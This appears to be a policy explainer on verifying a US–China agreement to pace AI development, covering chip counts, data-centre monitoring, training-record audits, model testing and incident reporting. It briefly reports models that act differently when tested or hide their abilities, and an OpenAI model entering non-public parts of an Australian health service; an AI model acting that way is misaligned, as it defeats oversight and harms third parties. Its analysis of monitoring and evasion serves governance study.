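The advanced chips used for AI come from a few factories. Inspectors could record each factory's output, give every chip an identity and make surprise visits to check that the chips were where their owners said. A chip could also help to prove its own location. A trusted server nearby sends it a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within five milliseconds must have come from less than 500 kilometres away. A cheat could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer.

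A good count would show whether a country had enough undeclared chips for a large training run, but not what anyone did with the declared ones. It would also miss smuggled chips, chips made before the count began, and chips from factories inspectors didn't know about.

It would be very hard to count chips accurately enough to detect a secret cluster. If China has the equivalent of 2.6 million H100s, as Epoch AI estimated in June, a secret cluster of 100,000 would be less than 4% of its total. The United States has about 20 million, so a cluster of the same size there would be 0.5%. China would therefore need to count American chips much more accurately than the United States would need to count Chinese ones, which Americans who worry about Chinese cheating rarely mention.

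Each government would learn from a chip register how much computing power its rival had and where it was, which would help anyone planning to sabotage or bomb data centres. Counting new chips is mostly bookkeeping, so it could begin fairly soon, but counting existing ones would take longer. Location checks would work only for chips with keys that nobody can copy.

### Monitoring large data centres

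With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 H100 chips draw roughly 140 megawatts, more than the average use of 100,000 American homes. Satellite images can show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines on that scale, and electricity records can show how heavily a site is being used. Each government can already do this without the other's permission, and the images reveal little that a determined rival couldn't find out another way.

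From outside, though, it is difficult to tell a data centre that trains a frontier model from one that answers customers' questions. Inspectors inside could look at the traffic between chips. In pre-training, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a model that serves users can run on a small group of chips that exchanges little data with other groups. An agreement could therefore slow the connections between groups, which would make pre-training very inefficient but leave the models serving users almost unaffected.

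Reinforcement learning weakens this method because the model spends most of its time attempting tasks, which looks much like serving users and needs much less communication between chips. Anyone cheating could also split a training run across many smaller sites and accept some loss of efficiency. China might find this easier than America, since it has spread so many of its chips across small data centres. Equipment that could measure or limit traffic between chips without recording its contents would also need more development before either country would trust it in its most valuable data centres.

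### Inspecting training records

Inspectors could ask a lab to show what its chips were used for, rather than guess. The lab would save copies of its model at regular intervals during training, along with the code and a record of the data used between copies. Inspectors would choose some of these intervals at random, repeat that part of the training and check that it produced the next saved copy.

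Inspectors would need to check only a small sample. If a lab had falsified the records for a share *f* of its computing time and inspectors checked *k* intervals, their chance of finding at least one false record would be 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. If 5% of the records were false, 60 checks would give a chance of about 95%. This assumes that a false record always fails the check. But chips round numbers slightly differently each time, so inspectors must allow small discrepancies, which a lab might exploit. The method also depends on an accurate count of the lab's chips, because hidden chips would not appear in its records.

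Training records would reveal the most to a rival, because they contain the model itself, the data and the methods that made it good. American labs that accuse Chinese companies of stealing their models through ordinary customer accounts won't give Chinese inspectors the models themselves. Repeating the training inside a sealed computer that reported only "pass" or "fail" might solve this, but both countries would have to trust the machine, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it. Researchers have tried such methods on models far smaller than today's, so a treaty couldn't rely on them yet.

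### Testing models before release

Testing measures what a model can do, so it can detect progress that came from better methods, which a count of chips would miss. It is also the most developed of these ways of checking, and American and British government testers have already used it on Chinese models.

They could do this without any agreement because the Chinese models were open. China's testers can't download America's best models, so China would gain more than the United States from exchanging test results. Bessent's November plan was more modest. He proposed sharing testing methods, which each country could use on its own models without showing the models to anyone.

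Testing a model before release comes too late to limit the pace of development, because the lab may already have been using the model internally for months, including to help build its successor. A lab could also keep its best model to itself and submit a weaker one. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, a danger that China's safety framework recognises. If testers share their exact questions, developers can train models on them, so the two governments would have to exchange methods while keeping some questions secret.

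### Two problems specific to these countries

Chip controls will probably make Chinese computing power harder to count, because they push China toward domestic chips, which only China can count. The US government can estimate how many Nvidia chips China has without Chinese help, because an American company sells them and a Taiwanese company makes them. Smuggling adds uncertainty, but the total supply is fairly well known.

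Controls may also increase the number of those chips. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs would push companies towards self-sufficiency. Bessent said this ambition was why Chinese companies had ordered so few H200s, although he thought they were "probably many years behind".

Suppose that in a few years China had home-made chips equivalent to 1 million H100s, and American intelligence could estimate this number to within 10%. An error of that size would be equivalent to 100,000 H100s, enough to finish the 10²⁶-operation run in a month. Export controls help verification for now, because keeping China's total small makes cheating harder, but they would hurt it later. Ending them wouldn't solve the problem, because Beijing has been holding back American chips that its companies were allowed to buy. The US could let China import more chips,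 with location checks, in return for inspections at Chinese chip factories. Beijing would probably ask for a lot, because it would be giving up secrecy about an industry it is trying to protect from American pressure.

The other problem is that progress also comes from better methods, not just more computation. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, then after two years a lab could achieve under the cap what would have taken nine times as much computation at the start. To hold capabilities steady, negotiators would have to reduce the cap by two-thirds every year. They would also have to agree on how fast methods were improving, which labs keep secret.

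AI-run research is even harder to check. From outside, a thousand copies of a model writing code and running small experiments look much like a thousand customers using a coding agent. Each experiment can be far below any cap on training. METR needed inside access to estimate how much Anthropic had accelerated. No Chinese lab is known to have a similar arrangement, and it is hard to imagine Anthropic giving a team from Beijing the same access. Each country could use its own inspectors and share their conclusions, but then each would have to trust the other's inspectors.

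This matters especially for labs such as DeepSeek, whose founder says its work on continual learning needs few chips. A cap on computation could stop America's most expensive project but fail to catch a much cheaper breakthrough in either China or America.

### What could they agree on instead?

The two governments could begin with agreements more modest than a limit on the pace of AI development. These would need much less verification but would do less about the danger that worries Amodei.

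| Agreement | What they must define | What they must check | Who gives up more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Which incidents count, and how soon to report them | Very little, though silence is hard to detect | The country with more accidents |
| Shared testing methods | Which dangers to test for | Whether each country uses the tests | Neither gives up much |
| Ban on fully automated self-improvement | How much human involvement is enough | How labs do their research | Probably America, whose labs seem further along |
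| Cap on training compute | The number, and what counts as one run | Chips, data centres and training records | America, which has more chips |

**Incident reporting** is closest to happening, since the leaders have already agreed to a channel. According to Kanchwala, Gong Ke wants the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report.

In June one of OpenAI's models entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that weren't open to the public, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's personal records had been accessed. Whether Washington should have told Beijing depends on how a reportable incident is defined. The victim was in a third country and the damage was apparently slight, but the incident suggested how the company's agents might behave elsewhere.

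A government could also misuse the channel by passing off a deliberate attack as an accident. This would work only occasionally, because repeated claims of accidents would soon make the other side suspicious.

**Shared testing methods** fit what Bessent proposed in November. EconoTimes quotes Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, as suggesting that cooperation start with nonsensitive technical information, although he thinks distrust could obstruct even that. Shared methods might at least help the governments identify what they disagree about. For example, they might find that they can both measure how well a model hides its abilities but disagree about when a model becomes too dangerous to release.

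**A ban on fully automated self-improvement** would help more than any other agreement because it addresses the greatest danger most directly. The idea has some support among Chinese experts, several of whom helped draft a 2024 red line against self-improvement without human approval. But the word "fully" leaves a large loophole, since a lab could comply by having an engineer approve each new model without understanding it. The governments could require something stronger, such as a waiting period before a new model works on its successor. However, only people inside the lab could confirm that it had waited, so this agreement would be the hardest for outsiders to check.

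**A cap on training compute** would be easier to write, because a number leaves less room for argument than a phrase about human involvement. But it would need chip counts, data-centre monitoring and training records, so it is the furthest from being ready. Any cap that Chinese labs couldn't reach with their present chips would restrict only American labs at first. Beijing might like that, but Washington would want something in return. A cap could also slow safety research, which may depend on studying more capable models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute this argument to people who favour racing.

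### Is it worth trying?

The best case for trying to coordinate is *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, published shortly before the September summit. It argues that the two governments need to share a fear of losing control of AI, but not to trust each other. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a runaway AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten that. The think tank suspects that Beijing is more afraid of a careless American lab than of its own labs, which it believes it can control. If so, China has a selfish reason to want America to slow down.

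The think tank wanted the September talks to produce five things:

1. an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings
2. a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI
3. a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
4. a joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public
5. a statement by Trump and Xi about the risk of losing control

The US and Chinese governments agreed to the red phone, at least on paper. They also agreed to a dialogue but have not said that it will cover pacing. They issued separate statements, and there is no public sign of the definition or the declaration.

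The definition might have been the most useful of these, because Beijing seemed to want one too. Around the beginning of September the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that observers widely read as a list of China's conditions. In it, CCTV asked for a distinction between a genuine security threat and "merely technological competition", and said America should first show that any rules applied to its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks America has mostly done this. Washington had used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, several state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier AI from 2028.

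The US government has shown that it can hold back the release of a model, and the Chinese government has shown the same through its licensing system. Neither has yet shown that it will stop a lab from training one. Under an agreement on pace, each government would have to do that with its own labs before it could promise anything to the other.

Critics reply that China wouldn't negotiate in good faith and that nobody could monitor or enforce an agreement. They are right about a strict limit on the pace of AI development in the next year or two. A government that wanted to cheat could hide its research among ordinary uses of AI, and the inspections that might reveal this would expose trade secrets.

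The critics' argument is much weaker against a limit on the very largest training runs. Hiding such a run would mean hiding a huge number of chips and their electricity supply, or accepting the delay and expense of spreading them out. Some cheating would still be possible, but a cheater restricted to smaller runs would gain less. The argument hardly applies to incident reports and shared testing methods, which would be useful even if the other side sometimes broke its word.

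The Center for American Progress is slightly too optimistic in seeing "little downside" in talking. A government can use talks to delay other measures, and Washington might soften its chip controls to preserve a dialogue that never produces anything. These risks justify setting deadlines but not refusing to talk. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." There is no public sign that he has asked the Chinese whether they would pause if America did.
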